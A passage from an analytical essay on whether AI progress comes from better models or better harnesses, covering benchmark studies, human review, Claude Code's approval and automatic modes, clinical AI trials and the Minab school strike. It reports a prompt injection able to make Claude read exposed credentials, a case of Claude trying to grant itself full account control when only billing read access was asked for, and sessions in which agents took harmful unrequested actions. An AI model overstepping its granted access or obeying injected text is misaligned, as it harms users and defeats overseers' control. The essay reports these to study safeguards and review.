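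The most direct way to measure progress in harnesses is to keep the model fixed and run older and newer versions of the same harness. *Don't Blame the Large Language Model* (2026) did this with 35 releases of Qwen Code, Alibaba's coding agent. Token use nearly doubled between the early and late releases, but the success rate fluctuated without improving overall. Liu and Han ran Claude Opus 5 in the current version of Claude Code and in a release from a year earlier, and its results on the 45 hard tasks were within one task of each other.

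These two tests cover only two products, both of which already had the basic loop and tools at the start of the period. Harness engineers may have made their largest gains earlier, or may have worked on features these benchmarks don't measure, such as permissions and convenience. Still, the tests give no sign that recent changes to coding harnesses drove the rise in coding scores, whereas new models in unchanged harnesses raised those scores by more than 20 points.

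Gundlach and colleagues estimate that better algorithms cut the cost of a given level of performance about tenfold a year, and they equate a hundredfold saving from a new harness with about two years of that progress. This is correct for a developer still using the wasteful harness, but each developer can make the switch only once. To keep pace with the models, harness designers would have to find another hundredfold saving in the next two years. Gundlach and colleagues say they cannot tell from their data how harnesses have improved over time or how much more they could improve.

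### Compute-equivalent gain

In 2023, Davidson and colleagues tried to put improvements made after training on the same scale as improvements from larger training runs. Their unit, the *compute-equivalent gain*, is the factor by which pretraining compute would have to increase to bring the same benefit. If P(C) is the performance of a model pretrained with compute C, and P*(C) is its performance with a better harness, the gain is the number g for which

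P(gC) = P*(C)

According to Gundlach and colleagues, the 2023 paper found that some techniques were worth as much as 10 to 100 times more pretraining compute. One of them, a harness called LATS that explores several possible sequences of actions before choosing one, was worth about 10 times more.

The unit makes very different improvements comparable, but its size depends on how well pretraining is working. Suppose that ten times more compute adds 8 points to a score. A harness that also adds 8 points then has a compute-equivalent gain of 10. If returns to pretraining fall to 4 points for each tenfold increase, the same harness has a gain of 100, because it would take two such increases to match it. In general, if a tenfold increase adds s points and the harness adds d points,

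g = 10^(d/s)

The gain can therefore rise sharply without any change to the harness, because extra pretraining compute has come to improve models less. This is a serious weakness for judging recent progress, since returns to pretraining had become disappointing by late 2024, while reinforcement learning was improving models with much less compute. A harness could look far more valuable when compared with a larger pretraining run than when compared with the next reasoning model.

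A compute-equivalent gain also measures the benefit of a harness at only one date. To measure growth, researchers would have to estimate the gain from the best available harness each year and see whether it rises. If the best harness in 2023 was equivalent to a tenfold increase in compute, and the best harness today is too, then by this measure harnesses have added nothing to progress since 2023, even if they are very useful.

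## Whether better models make the harness unnecessary

The third premise of the claim that progress will come from systems is that the gains from a better harness survive the next model. Many researchers at the large AI companies instead expect each new model to take over functions that the harness used to supply, so that developers can delete the code.

### The argument for absorption

The argument draws on *The Bitter Lesson*, an essay in which the computer scientist Rich Sutton (2019) looked back over 70 years of AI research and found the same pattern in chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. Researchers built their own knowledge of a problem into a program, which helped at first. Then the gains levelled off, and a more general method that could use far more computing power did better. The program that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search,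 to the dismay of researchers who had tried to encode how people understand chess. A harness that makes a model plan, then write, then review also contains its designer's ideas about how to work.

Recent history fits this pattern. In 2022, people found that models answered better when told to reason step by step, and developers then built systems that called a model many times to make it reason. Later models were trained to reason at length without such help. Noam Brown, who worked on OpenAI's first reasoning models, said in Latent Space's *Scaling Test Time Compute to Multi-Agent Civilizations* (June 2025) that the elaborate systems built around GPT-4o had become unnecessary and in many ways made results worse. Brown called harnesses a "crutch" and advised developers not to spend six months on something a new model might make useless.

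Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research judged in *What's going on with AI progress and trends?* (2025) that harnesses had so far brought "extremely minimal gains" on general autonomous software engineering. Greenblatt thought developers could get most or all of the benefit by giving a model a few general tools and a lot of reinforcement learning. A commenter objected that the search company Perplexity had partly matched OpenAI's Deep Research product in about two weeks, which left little time to train a model. Greenblatt replied that the judgment covered only general software work, and that harnesses had helped in narrower fields.

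Developers can also deliberately train a model to do what a particular harness does. *Training with Harnesses* (2026) uses a harness to produce training data for a model that later runs without it. This approach has limits, as the student models of Gai, Block and Risteski showed.

Sutton's bitter lesson counts against harnesses that prescribe how to solve a problem, but not against harnesses that let a model use more computing power on it. His essay names two methods that keep improving with more computing power, learning and search. A harness that generates hundreds of proofs and keeps the one that Lean accepts is using search.

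### What developers removed as models improved

Anthropic's *Harness design for long-running application development* (March 2026) gives the most detailed account of parts of a harness becoming unnecessary as models improve. An Anthropic engineer built a harness that turned a request of a sentence or so into a complete application. An earlier harness had regularly cleared the context and started a new agent with a handover note, because Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to stop work early as it neared its own estimate of its context limit. Opus 4.5 largely did not do this, so the engineer dropped the resets.

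The new harness had three agents. A planner expanded the request into a specification, a generator built one feature at a time, and an evaluator clicked through the running application and reported bugs. When Opus 4.6 came out, the engineer stopped dividing the work into features, and the generator worked coherently for more than two hours. The evaluator now checked the work only at the end.

The engineer kept the planner and evaluator. Without the planner, the generator built applications with fewer features. The evaluator still found parts that looked finished but weren't, such as a record button that captured no sound. Running the evaluator was a waste of money on work that Opus 4.6 did well alone, but it helped on harder parts. The engineer concluded that better models change which work on harnesses is useful, but don't reduce how much of it there is. The evidence is a handful of applications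 that the engineer judged personally, so it is better evidence of which parts became unnecessary than of how much the others added.

*An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (Fan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of individual harness parts by switching them on and off. The table shows these effects on SWE-bench Verified, in percentage points, for the smallest and largest of the study's three Nemotron models. The context management figures are averages across four methods of shortening the history, each compared with a harness that ends the run when the context window is full.

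| Part added | Nemotron-3 30B | Nemotron-3 550B |
|---|---|---|
| A written plan that the model keeps updating | +11.6 | −2.0 |
| File and search tools in addition to a shell | +15.0 | −3.6 |
| Context management, 32,000-token window | +12.2 | +48.4 |
| Context management, 128,000-token window | +0.2 | +6.3 |

The first two rows match what absorption predicts. The plan and the extra tools helped the small model a great deal and slightly lowered the large one's score, although planning cut the large model's costs by about 30%. Context management helped the large model more than the small one. A model that can solve a problem in 100 steps loses more when the harness stops it after 30 than a model that would have failed anyway. This benefit shrinks if the model has a longer context window, but not if the model is more intelligent and the window stays the same.

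### Parts that a model cannot replace

Planning aids and context resets rest on assumptions about what the model can't do alone. An Anthropic engineer wrote that this is true of every part of a harness, but a rule that a manager must approve payments exists because the model can make them.

*Hidden Technical Debt of AI Systems* (2026), an engineer's blog post, describes the harness of a product in use as a set of constraints: a short list of permitted tools, credentials with narrow rights, approval for actions that change something, an audit log and an emergency stop. It argues that read-only access should be a setting of the tool, not an instruction in the prompt. A model can ignore an instruction, but it cannot change a database that gives the agent no write access. Somebody also has to grant the model the right to read a company's private records, since it cannot give itself that right.

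Better models can make some parts of the harness more important. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes an early version of its hosted agent service that ran the code Claude wrote in the same container as the access credentials. An attacker could get the credentials with a prompt injection that made Claude read them. Anthropic moved the credentials out of reach of the generated code. Narrowing what each credential allowed would have relied on a guess about what Claude could not do with limited access, and that guess becomes less reliable as Claude improves. Anthropic also stores each session's log outside the harness, so that a new copy of the harness can take over after a crash.

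Some parts contain both a judgment, which a better model can take over, and a function that has to stay outside it:

| Part | What a better model can take over | What stays outside |
|---|---|---|
| Planning and division of work | Nearly all of it | Limits on time and money |
| Tools | Choosing and combining them | Running them, and access to private data |
| Memory | Deciding what to keep | Storing it between sessions |
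| Checking | Finding mistakes | Tests, and the power to block a result |
| Permissions | Judging whether an action is risky | Enforcing the decision |
| Isolation and logs | Very little | Nearly all of it |

Claude Code's automatic mode is already an example for the row on permissions. A second Claude reads each command and judges whether it is safe, which replaces some fixed rules, but the harness still does the blocking. Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design* (2026) recommends the mode only for tasks where users trust the general direction, and suggests giving actions that are hard to reverse their own tools, which require user confirmation.

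A model might still need restricted permissions even if it became completely trustworthy, because it could be deceived or misunderstand an instruction, and because an auditor would need more than the model's own account. Organisations restrict employees they trust for the same reasons.

### Memory and self-checking

Larger context windows may not remove the need for memory tools, because stronger models seem to use those tools better. In Anthropic's tests on BrowseComp, a set of difficult web searches, Sonnet 4.5 scored 43% regardless of its budget for summarising its own history. With the same setup, Opus 4.5 reached 68% and Opus 4.6 reached 84%. Some of that increase must come from better searching in general, but Sonnet's flat score suggests that it could not use the extra summaries at all.

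The difference is clearer in the notes the models kept while playing Pokémon. After 14,000 steps, Sonnet 3.5 was still in the second town and had 31 files, two of which recorded nearly the same facts about caterpillars. At the same point, Opus 4.6 had won three gym badges and had ten organised files, which included lessons from its own defeats. File storage remained a useful part of the harness, and it was more useful with the better model.

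Self-checking is more likely to need replacing. *How Do Agent Harnesses Create Value?* (Zhang, Xu and Chen, 2026) tested agents on customer service requests for a simulated shop. In a separate call, the same model then read up to the last eight messages and decided whether to accept the result. It rejected 83 of 137 wrong results (61%) and 16 of 92 right ones (17%), for less than a cent per case. This raised the share of accepted results that were right from about 40% to 58%.

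The same check would do harm with a much better agent. If the agent got 98 of 100 results right, the check would stop one of the two wrong ones and hold back about 17 right ones. Its false alarms would have to become much rarer as the agent improved. This is less of a problem for a verifier that has information the agent lacks. Zhang, Xu and Chen's check could not see the shop's database, and it rejected a refund that had already gone out. A rule in the payment system could have compared the refund with the order before the money was sent.

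### A prediction that failed

Starace, whose GAIA study compared three harnesses, had predicted that stronger models would depend less on which one they used. On the easier questions, the gap between the best and worst harness did shrink among Anthropic's models, from 25 points for Haiku 4.5 to 13 for Sonnet 4.6 and 3 for Opus 4.7. On the harder questions, it did not shrink steadily. The gaps were 26, 22 and 28 points, or 20, 10 and 14 if attempts that failed because of the software fault are counted as wrong. GPT-5.5, another leading model, had gaps of only 4 and 6 points.

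The results probably differ between the two levels because Opus had little left to gain on easy questions. On hard ones, a strong model may also make better use of a plan or a reviewer's comments. The study is good evidence against a simple rule that stronger models depend less on the harness. But the models ran without extended reasoning, so the results are only weak evidence of how much today's models need a planner in ordinary use.

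Greenblatt has since become more favourable to harnesses as well. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (April 2026) called them "increasingly" important for work that would fill at least a third of a model's context window. With a harness that Greenblatt wrote, agents did what looked like 3 to 12 months of human work on each of two software projects. One purpose of the harness was to compensate for Opus 4.5's tendency to skip large parts of a task, which later models may not have. But the models of 2025 could not have done projects of this size, so this kind of harness became necessary because models had improved.

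### Training a model and a harness together

Companies increasingly develop the model and the harness together, whereas absorption assumes that only the model changes. In reinforcement learning for agents, the model makes its attempts inside a harness, so the harness determines what the model learns from, as *Co-Harness* (2026) points out. Along with the skill itself, the model learns the names of the tools, the format of error messages and the moment when the history gets shortened.

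A model trained with one harness can do badly with another. When Fan and colleagues gave the smallest Nemotron only a shell, 66% of its runs on command-line tasks ended after it requested tools that were not available. *The Interplay of Harness Design and Post-Training in LLM Agents* (2026) reports on a 3-billion-parameter model trained on simulated household chores. The model scored lower when a richer harness was added after training than when it trained with that harness from the start, by 4.2 points for one harness and 10.1 for another.

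The most striking case involving leading models comes from CORE-Bench, which tests whether an agent can reproduce a scientific paper's results from its code and data. The team behind the Holistic Agent Leaderboard tested many models in one standard harness, CORE-Agent. In December 2025, after the researcher Nicholas Carlini reported much better results with a different harness, Claude Code, the team confirmed them in *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*.

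| Model | CORE-Agent | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 33% | 47% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 51% | about 42% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 44% | 62% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 42% | 78% |

Correcting the grading of eight tasks and removing one that had become impossible raised the last figure to 95%. Only two failures remained, so the test has roughly 40 tasks. The reversal for Opus 4.1 is about four tasks and could be partly luck, but the 36-point gap for Opus 4.5 is far too large to be explained by luck.

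The team offered two possible explanations. Anthropic may have tuned its 4.5 models to work in Claude Code, or CORE-Agent's detailed instructions, which had helped weaker models, may have hindered a stronger one. METR's finding that Opus 4.5 did no better in Claude Code than in a simple loop favours the second explanation, though METR used different tasks. Running Opus 4.5 in CORE-Agent without the detailed instructions would test this directly. If the second explanation is right, an outdated harness held the model back on CORE-Bench, and tuning for Claude Code may have had little to do with the result.

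### What this means for independent developers

The leaderboard team concluded that Anthropic and OpenAI can train their models to suit Claude Code and Codex, while outside developers have to adapt to each new model after its release. This is worrying for companies that build products on other companies' models, because models would become harder to swap for one another and their makers would gain influence over the products built on them.

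The size of this advantage is uncertain. Latent Space's *Is Harness Engineering real?* (2026) reports tests by the data company Scale AI in which Opus 4.6 scored 2.5 points higher in Claude Code than in a generic harness, while GPT-5.2 scored higher in the generic harness than in its maker's. It also notes that people on both sides of the debate mostly sell the product they favor, whether models or harnesses. Model makers could make their models less dependent on a particular harness by training them in several at once, which *Learning What vs. Learning How* (2026) describes as an active area of research.

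An independent developer's safest investments are the parts that no model release can replace, such as permissions, logs, connections to a customer's records, and tests based on the customer's real work. Brown made a similar exception for data used to train a model on a company's own tasks, because the company can reuse the data on the next model. Planning prompts and fixed divisions of work are also worth having if they help now, but a developer should expect to delete them and test each new model without them.

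CORE-Bench also shows how strongly the effects of model and harness can depend on each other. Moving from Opus 4.1 in CORE-Agent to Opus 4.5 in Claude Code raises the score by 27 points. Changing either the model or the harness alone lowers the score by 9 points, and then changing the other adds 36. Averaging each one's effect over the two orders therefore doesn't describe what it contributes alone. Gundlach and colleagues likewise found that a harness that greatly helps one model can hinder another. A buyer can still measure which combination works best, but a score for the model or the harness alone may not predict how the two will perform together.

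## Human review: when it improves results and when it does not

People who expect AI progress to come from better systems rather than better models often rely on human review to catch the mistakes that models and harnesses still make. Review can catch these mistakes, but it can also miss most of them or add new ones, depending on what reviewers can see, how much time they have and how good the system already is.

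### Four forms of review

Suppose a company uses an agent to pay its suppliers' invoices. It can involve a person in several ways:

- *Approval before each action.* A clerk confirms every payment before the harness sends it. This can stop a mistake before any money moves, but the agent has to wait and the clerk has to read every request.
- *Supervision with power to interrupt.* A clerk watches the agent work and stops it when something looks wrong. The agent works faster, but the clerk may notice a wrong payment only after it has gone out.
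- *Review of samples afterwards.* An auditor checks 200 of last month's payments. This cannot prevent those errors, but it may reveal that the agent keeps misreading one supplier's invoices.
- *Responsibility without review.* A finance director answers for the payments without looking at any. The director catches no errors, though the prospect of blame may be a reason to pay for better tests.

People use the phrase "human in the loop" for all of these, so it gives a customer little idea of how many errors a person will catch.

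### When review reduces errors

Suppose the agent handles 10,000 invoices and gets 200 wrong. A reviewer who reads all of them and corrects half of the errors leaves 100. Now suppose the company sorts the invoices by risk, and the riskiest 1,000 contain 160 of the errors. A reviewer who reads only those has ten times as long for each and might correct 80% of the errors, or 128. That would leave 72 errors for the same hours of work, with 32 in the risky pile and 40 among the 9,000 invoices that nobody read.

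So far the reviewer has never turned a correct payment into a wrong one. Let N be the number of outputs, e the share that are wrong, c the share of errors the reviewer corrects and f the share of correct outputs the reviewer spoils. The number of errors left is

N[e(1 − c) + (1 − e)f]

Review therefore helps only if ec > (1 − e)f. If 2% of outputs are wrong, there are 49 right ones for every wrong one, so the reviewer must be more than 49 times as likely to correct a wrong output as to spoil a right one. This condition is much stricter than the one for an automatic verifier whose rejections trigger a new attempt, because the reviewer's answer replaces the agent's.

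| What the reviewer does | Errors corrected | Errors added | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads nothing | 0 | 0 | 200 |
| Reads all 10,000, corrects half of the errors | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| The same, but spoils 1% of correct payments | 100 | 98 | 198 |
| Reads the riskiest 1,000, corrects 80% | 128 | 0 | 72 |
| The same, but spoils 1% of correct payments | 128 | 8 | 80 |
| Reads a random 1,000, corrects 80% | 16 | 0 | 184 |

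If a reviewer wrongly overturns one in a hundred correct payments, having them review every payment is almost pointless. The problem gets worse as the agent improves, as it does when a model checks its own work. If only 20 of 10,000 payments were wrong and the reviewer caught half of them, they would correct 10 errors and add about 100.

Reading only the risky cases works only if the company can find them. This method beats reading everything only if the risky pile contains more than 125 of the 200 errors. The GAIA results of Rabanser and colleagues suggest that an agent's stated confidence may not be reliable enough to sort cases this well. A company might do better to sort by plain facts, such as a large amount, a new bank account or an invoice that matches no order.

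### Trials of people working with AI

The broadest evidence on how well people and AI work together is *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024), in which Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone of MIT pooled 106 experiments that compared people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the combination did better than people alone but 0.23 standard deviations worse (95% interval 0.07 to 0.39) than whichever of the two was better alone.

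The effect of combining people and AI depended heavily on which was better at the task alone. In one experiment on identifying birds in pictures, people scored 81%, the AI 73% and the two together 90%. In another, on spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI scored 73%, people 55% and the two together 69%. People who are good at a task are probably also better at judging when to overrule the AI. The experiments appeared between 2020 and mid-2023, so the average is weak evidence of how people work with the models of 2026. Expecting the combination to beat the better of the two is also a hard standard. A hospital that cannot leave a diagnosis to an AI will care more about whether its doctors do better with the AI than without it.

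A much larger test comes from breast cancer screening, where two radiologists traditionally read each mammogram. According to Lund University, an AI system in the Swedish MASAI trial gave each mammogram a risk score that determined whether one or two radiologists would read it. The AI also marked suspicious areas. HealthDay's *AI-supported mammography screening noninferior to double reading for interval cancer rate* (2026) reports that the researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to this method or to ordinary double reading.

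*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom, Josefsson and colleagues, 2026) counted *interval cancers*, which screening did not detect and doctors diagnosed before the next round or within two years of the last one. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it, or about 82 cases against 93. The difference could easily be chance, but the researchers had set out to show only that screening with AI was no worse. Screening caught 80.5% of cancers with AI and 73.8% without it. It correctly cleared 98.5% of women without cancer in both groups, according to epocrates, a medical information service. An earlier analysis had found that AI cut the radiologists' reading by 44%, according to ICT&health's *AI-supported mammography leads to fewer aggressive breast cancers* (2026).

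MASAI is thus a real example of the calculation for the risky pile. The radiologists did less reading, spent more of their time on the images most likely to show cancer, and found more cancers without raising more false alarms. But the trial had no group in which the AI decided alone, so it cannot show how much the radiologists added to the AI. It also doesn't separate the benefit of sorting the images from the benefit of marking them.

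At Penda Health's clinics in Kenya, a tool called AI Consult checks clinicians' work, whereas usually a person checks the AI's. It reads a clinician's notes during the visit and warns of possible mistakes, and the clinician decides whether to act. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support* (2025), a study of about 40,000 visits, found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians with the tool. Across Penda, that would prevent diagnostic errors in 22,000 visits a year and treatment errors in 29,000. The gains depended on a deliberate effort to get clinicians to use the tool.

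A later randomised trial, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), found no clear effect on patients. It assigned 103 clinical officers, who hold a three-year diploma and often treat patients without a doctor, to work with or without AI Consult. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients whose clinician had the tool and 2.0% of the others. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the uncertainty interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. The adjustment probably reversed the direction because the two groups' patients were spread unevenly across the clinics, one of which contributed 329 patients with the tool and 24 without it.

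The clinicians' recorded work did improve. When experts graded 2,000 of the records, the odds of a better rating were 74% higher with the tool for the diagnosis and 71% higher for the treatment plan. Most patients in primary care recover either way, so even an improvement in care may prevent few failures. A clinician named Njeri told Michigan Public (2026) that the tool had helped her find a baby's heart defect that she would otherwise have missed. Although this matters enormously to the family, one such case hardly changes the average in a trial this size.

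Clinicians also ignored much of the advice. The experts examined 1,000 of the tool's most serious warnings and rated 92% as mostly or definitely safe and appropriate. The clinicians followed 19.5% fully, 57.3% partly and 23.2% not at all, and the experts thought only 28.4% of these decisions were justified. The experts read the notes later and may not have known everything the clinicians saw in the room. But if they are roughly right, better advice from a newer model than the trial's GPT-4o would not be enough to improve care, because clinicians would still have to act on it.

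### Automation bias and loss of skill

Human review can also fail because of *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without checking it properly. In a 2023 experiment by Thomas Dratsch and colleagues, 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI. The most experienced were right 82% of the time when the suggestion was right and 46% of the time when it was wrong. For the least experienced, the figures were 80% and 20%. Many of them would presumably have rated those mammograms correctly without a suggestion.

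A company can reduce this effect by asking reviewers for their own judgment before showing them the system's answer. That takes as long as doing the work without AI, so it makes the most sense for a small number of risky cases.

Reviewers may also lose the skill that reviewing requires. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied doctors at four Polish centres who had begun using AI to find growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. In examinations done without AI, the doctors found at least one such growth in 28.4% of patients before AI was introduced and in 22.4% afterwards. The study was observational, so a change in patients or workload may explain part of the drop. Agweyu and colleagues cite it in warning that long reliance on AI could erode clinicians' skills, though their own trial was too short to detect this. If the effect is real, a reviewer's catch rate in the first month will overstate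 the rate in the third year.

### How people supervise coding agents

By default, Claude Code used to ask users for approval before it ran a command or changed a file. Users approved 97% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). A high approval rate does not prove carelessness, because even a perfect reviewer would approve nearly every request if nearly all of them were harmless.

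In an experiment, Anthropic had a research vendor recruit 1,053 paid testers for a coding study without telling them what it was measuring. Once in each session, the researchers replaced the text of an ordinary request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it came after 50 or more requests. The check in Claude Code's automatic mode blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

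The testers refused 6 of the 116 commands that the automatic check let through, so having a person review the commands that passed the check would have raised the catch rate only from 89.0% to 89.6%.

Anthropic sells the product. The testers were not working on their own code, so they probably had less reason to be careful than a programmer with a live database, but low stakes alone do not easily explain why they became less careful as the session went on. A bigger gap in the evidence is that Anthropic does not report how often the testers or the automatic check refused harmless commands. Each session tested one dangerous command, so a check that blocked every command would have scored 100%.

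Many users had already stopped reviewing. About 62% had at some point switched off approval requests altogether or told Claude Code not to ask again about commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with the requests switched off. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls the cause "approval fatigue". If a safeguard annoys people so much that they disable it, they can end up less safe than with a weaker one they would have kept.

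The automatic check became the default for most individual users and small teams in August 2026. It allows ordinary actions and blocks those that look destructive, irreversible or directed outside the user's environment. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. In one case, an Anthropic employee asked for permission to read billing data, and Claude tried to grant a role with full control of the account. The check detected the mismatch. Osmani's *Agentic Autonomy Levels* describes a similar feature in OpenAI's Codex, Auto-review, which passes such decisions to a second agent.

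Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. In 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automatic check, the AI took a harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested and that was at least as serious as deleting rows from a live database. This is weaker evidence than the experiment, because users chose the mode themselves and may have used each mode for different kinds of work. Another limitation is that a model graded the harm.

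People pay much more attention to approval requests that are worth making. Users rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented for approval, compared with 3% of the single actions. Approving a plan takes one decision instead of a hundred, and users can compare the plan with what they want. Someone who doesn't recognise a dangerous command may still see at once that the agent is about to build the wrong thing.

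Experienced users let Claude Code act without approval more often than new users do, but they also interrupt it more often. The evidence comes from an Anthropic report from February 2026, before the automatic check existed, reposted in The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026). According to jc-aiwiki's notes on the report, users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent act without any approval in about 20% of sessions, and users with 750 or more did so in over 40%. Experienced users interrupted in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for new users. Users who let the agent run have to step in when it goes wrong, which is rarely necessary if they approve every step. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* interprets the pattern similarly.

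The report cannot show that interruptions caught more errors than approvals did. People with 750 sessions are also a select group, since those who disliked the product will have left. Supervision becomes harder as turns get longer, because few people will watch a screen closely for 45 minutes. The longest 0.1% of turns grew from under 25 minutes in October 2025 to over 45 minutes in January 2026, although the typical turn still took about 45 seconds.

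Kai, an engineer quoted in Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production*, runs three or four agents at once and checks on them when necessary. But when an agent reviews a colleague's code on Kai's behalf, Kai reads every review before it goes out. In effect, Kai selects the riskier work by hand for human review. Anthropic similarly still recommends that users review risky changes to live systems themselves.

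### Speed and the choice of targets in Iran

All of this assumes that a reviewer can take more time if necessary, but in war, delay can also cost lives. When the United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026, they struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, according to *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026). They used the Maven Smart System, Palantir software that combines intelligence from many sources and helps officers find targets and plan strikes. Maven used Anthropic's Claude. The New York Times (2026) reported that Claude did not create targets directly but helped to identify points of interest for intelligence officers.

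The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran* (2026) cites Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, as saying that AI had cut some processes from hours or days to seconds. A thousand targets in a day averages one every 86 seconds, but each check could have taken longer because teams can work in parallel and planners may have prepared many targets in advance. Twenty teams would have had nearly half an hour for each target. Steven Feldstein, a former US official, told O'Connor that the time for review was "exceedingly small", but the military has not published a figure.

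On the first day, missiles hit a girls' school in the town of Minab. Airwars (2026), which records civilian casualties, counts at least 157 dead, most of them children. Iranian state media reported 182. By June, the United States had not formally admitted causing the deaths, though it had said that the attack "correlated" with its strikes on a base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard.

In *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike*, Chennamkulath (2026) draws on a Bloomberg investigation to explain how the mistake probably arose. The school stood on land that was once part of a military compound, and US databases still listed it as a military site. For years, satellite images had shown a playground and walls separating the school from the base. Some analysts had noticed the changes, but nobody entered them in the main targeting database.

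Officials disagree about what part AI played in the Iran school strike. In March, some told The New York Times that the cause was probably human error rather than new technology. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* reported the same view from its own sources. By September, officials familiar with the Pentagon's investigation were listing heavy reliance on AI among the causes, along with outdated intelligence and rushed timelines. Palantir says there is no evidence its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026).

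These accounts conflict less than they seem to. People failed to update the record, and software that turns records into targets faster does the same with wrong records. If one target in 1,000 is wrong, a campaign of 1,000 strikes would hit about one wrong target, and the 13,000 strikes of the war's first weeks would hit about 13, unless checking also improves.

More time for review would not necessarily have saved the school. As Semafor points out, a reviewer who saw only the outdated record had little reason to doubt it. The reviewer needed different information, such as a recent satellite image next to an old one. A person who checks a conclusion against the same faulty source will usually confirm it. Voting among copies of one model is limited for a similar reason, since the copies tend to make the same mistakes.

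However, according to Cohen, in the CNN report *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, databases contained warnings that the intelligence on possible targets was badly out of date. Senior commanders bypassed the warnings, and two sources attributed this to "expediency" in the rush to supply targets. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) adds that the warnings were part of the platform the military used to develop its targets. If so, the system had marked the risky cases, and the commanders chose not to review them again.

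Review after the strike was also incomplete. The military normally has analysts study all the relevant intelligence after a notable strike. Cohen's sources said nobody had ordered such a study by early July, while a US official said a separate investigation was meant to replace it. Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that the biggest risk comes from failing to check the answer afterwards, not from whether a human or a machine makes the decision.

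The military has since changed Maven to look for inconsistencies in the intelligence behind a target, according to The Yeshiva World's *Targeting Overhaul* (2026), which draws on Bloomberg. Commanders still make the decision, and Maven cannot correct the main databases itself. This is a sensible use of AI, since a program can compare thousands of old and new images and no team of analysts would have time to. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* notes that some drones in Iraq and Afghanistan filmed around the clock and nobody ever watched the footage. But the new warnings will help only if commanders don't bypass them as they did earlier ones.

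The Pentagon had not released its findings by late November, and outsiders do not know whether a person or the software first proposed the school as a target, whether Claude processed any information about it, or how long the last reviewer looked at it. They also cannot tell whether AI raised or lowered the rate of wrong strikes per target. People make such mistakes without AI too, as when the crew of a US warship shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 and killed 290 people. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) found no evidence that early use of Maven in Somalia reduced harm to civilians, but that was a different conflict and an older version of the software.

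### When the system is better than its reviewer

In a 2024 trial by Goh and colleagues, 50 doctors worked through written cases, which leave out the work of questioning and examining a patient. Doctors with access to GPT-4 scored 76% on diagnostic reasoning, and those with only their usual resources scored 74%. GPT-4 alone scored about 16 points higher than the doctors without it. The doctors who used GPT-4 therefore gained almost nothing from a model that outperformed them on these cases. As models improve, more reviewers will be in this position.

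Suppose a system answers 98% of yes-or-no questions correctly, a reviewer answers 90% correctly, and their errors are independent. Over 10,000 cases, they disagree in 1,160. The system is right in 980 of these and the reviewer in 180. If the reviewer overruled the system whenever they disagreed, accuracy would fall from 98% to 90%. But the disagreements include 180 of the system's 200 errors, so those cases are well worth checking again with a new measurement or a better expert.

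Having the reviewer answer all 10,000 questions without seeing the system's answers is expensive and uses up most of the time the system would save. A second model could do this first reading for less money, but models often make the same mistakes, and comparing their answers would not reveal those.

Checking work is often easier than doing it. Lean verifies a proof automatically, so a person only has to check the statement being proved. A manager who cannot program can still try out a finished application. In such cases, the reviewer only needs to be good enough at the part left to check, not better than the system at the whole task. This advantage disappears when the reviewer would have to repeat the work to judge it, as with a long legal analysis in which any one of 200 citations might fail to support its point.

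Reviewers may also know things that the system does not. A nurse may know that a patient cannot afford a drug, and a clerk may know that a supplier went bankrupt yesterday. Giving the system such facts beforehand usually helps more than having a person correct its answers afterwards. People cannot always specify their goals beforehand, however, because they do not always know what they want until they see a proposal. That is probably one reason users of Claude Code reject so many plans, and their preferences will matter just as much when the model is more capable.

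Auditing samples becomes harder as the system improves. If an auditor checks 300 random outputs and finds no errors, the auditor can be 95% confident only that the true error rate is below about 1%. Showing that it is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 outputs without an error. If the auditor notices only half of the errors, the same clean result shows only that the rate is below 0.2%. An organisation can estimate how much its reviewers miss by planting known errors among the real cases, much as Anthropic did with its dangerous commands. It should repeat the test from time to time, since reviewers may become less attentive or lose their skills.

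## What integration has yielded in workplaces

The fourth premise of the claim that progress will come from systems is that the difficulty of integrating AI limits its benefit more than the models' intelligence does. To integrate an agent, a company has to review its work, connect it to company records, decide what it may do and change the jobs around it. If this work is the main obstacle, a company should gain a great deal by doing it well with the models it already has, and little by only switching to a better model.

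### Amdahl's law applied to a job

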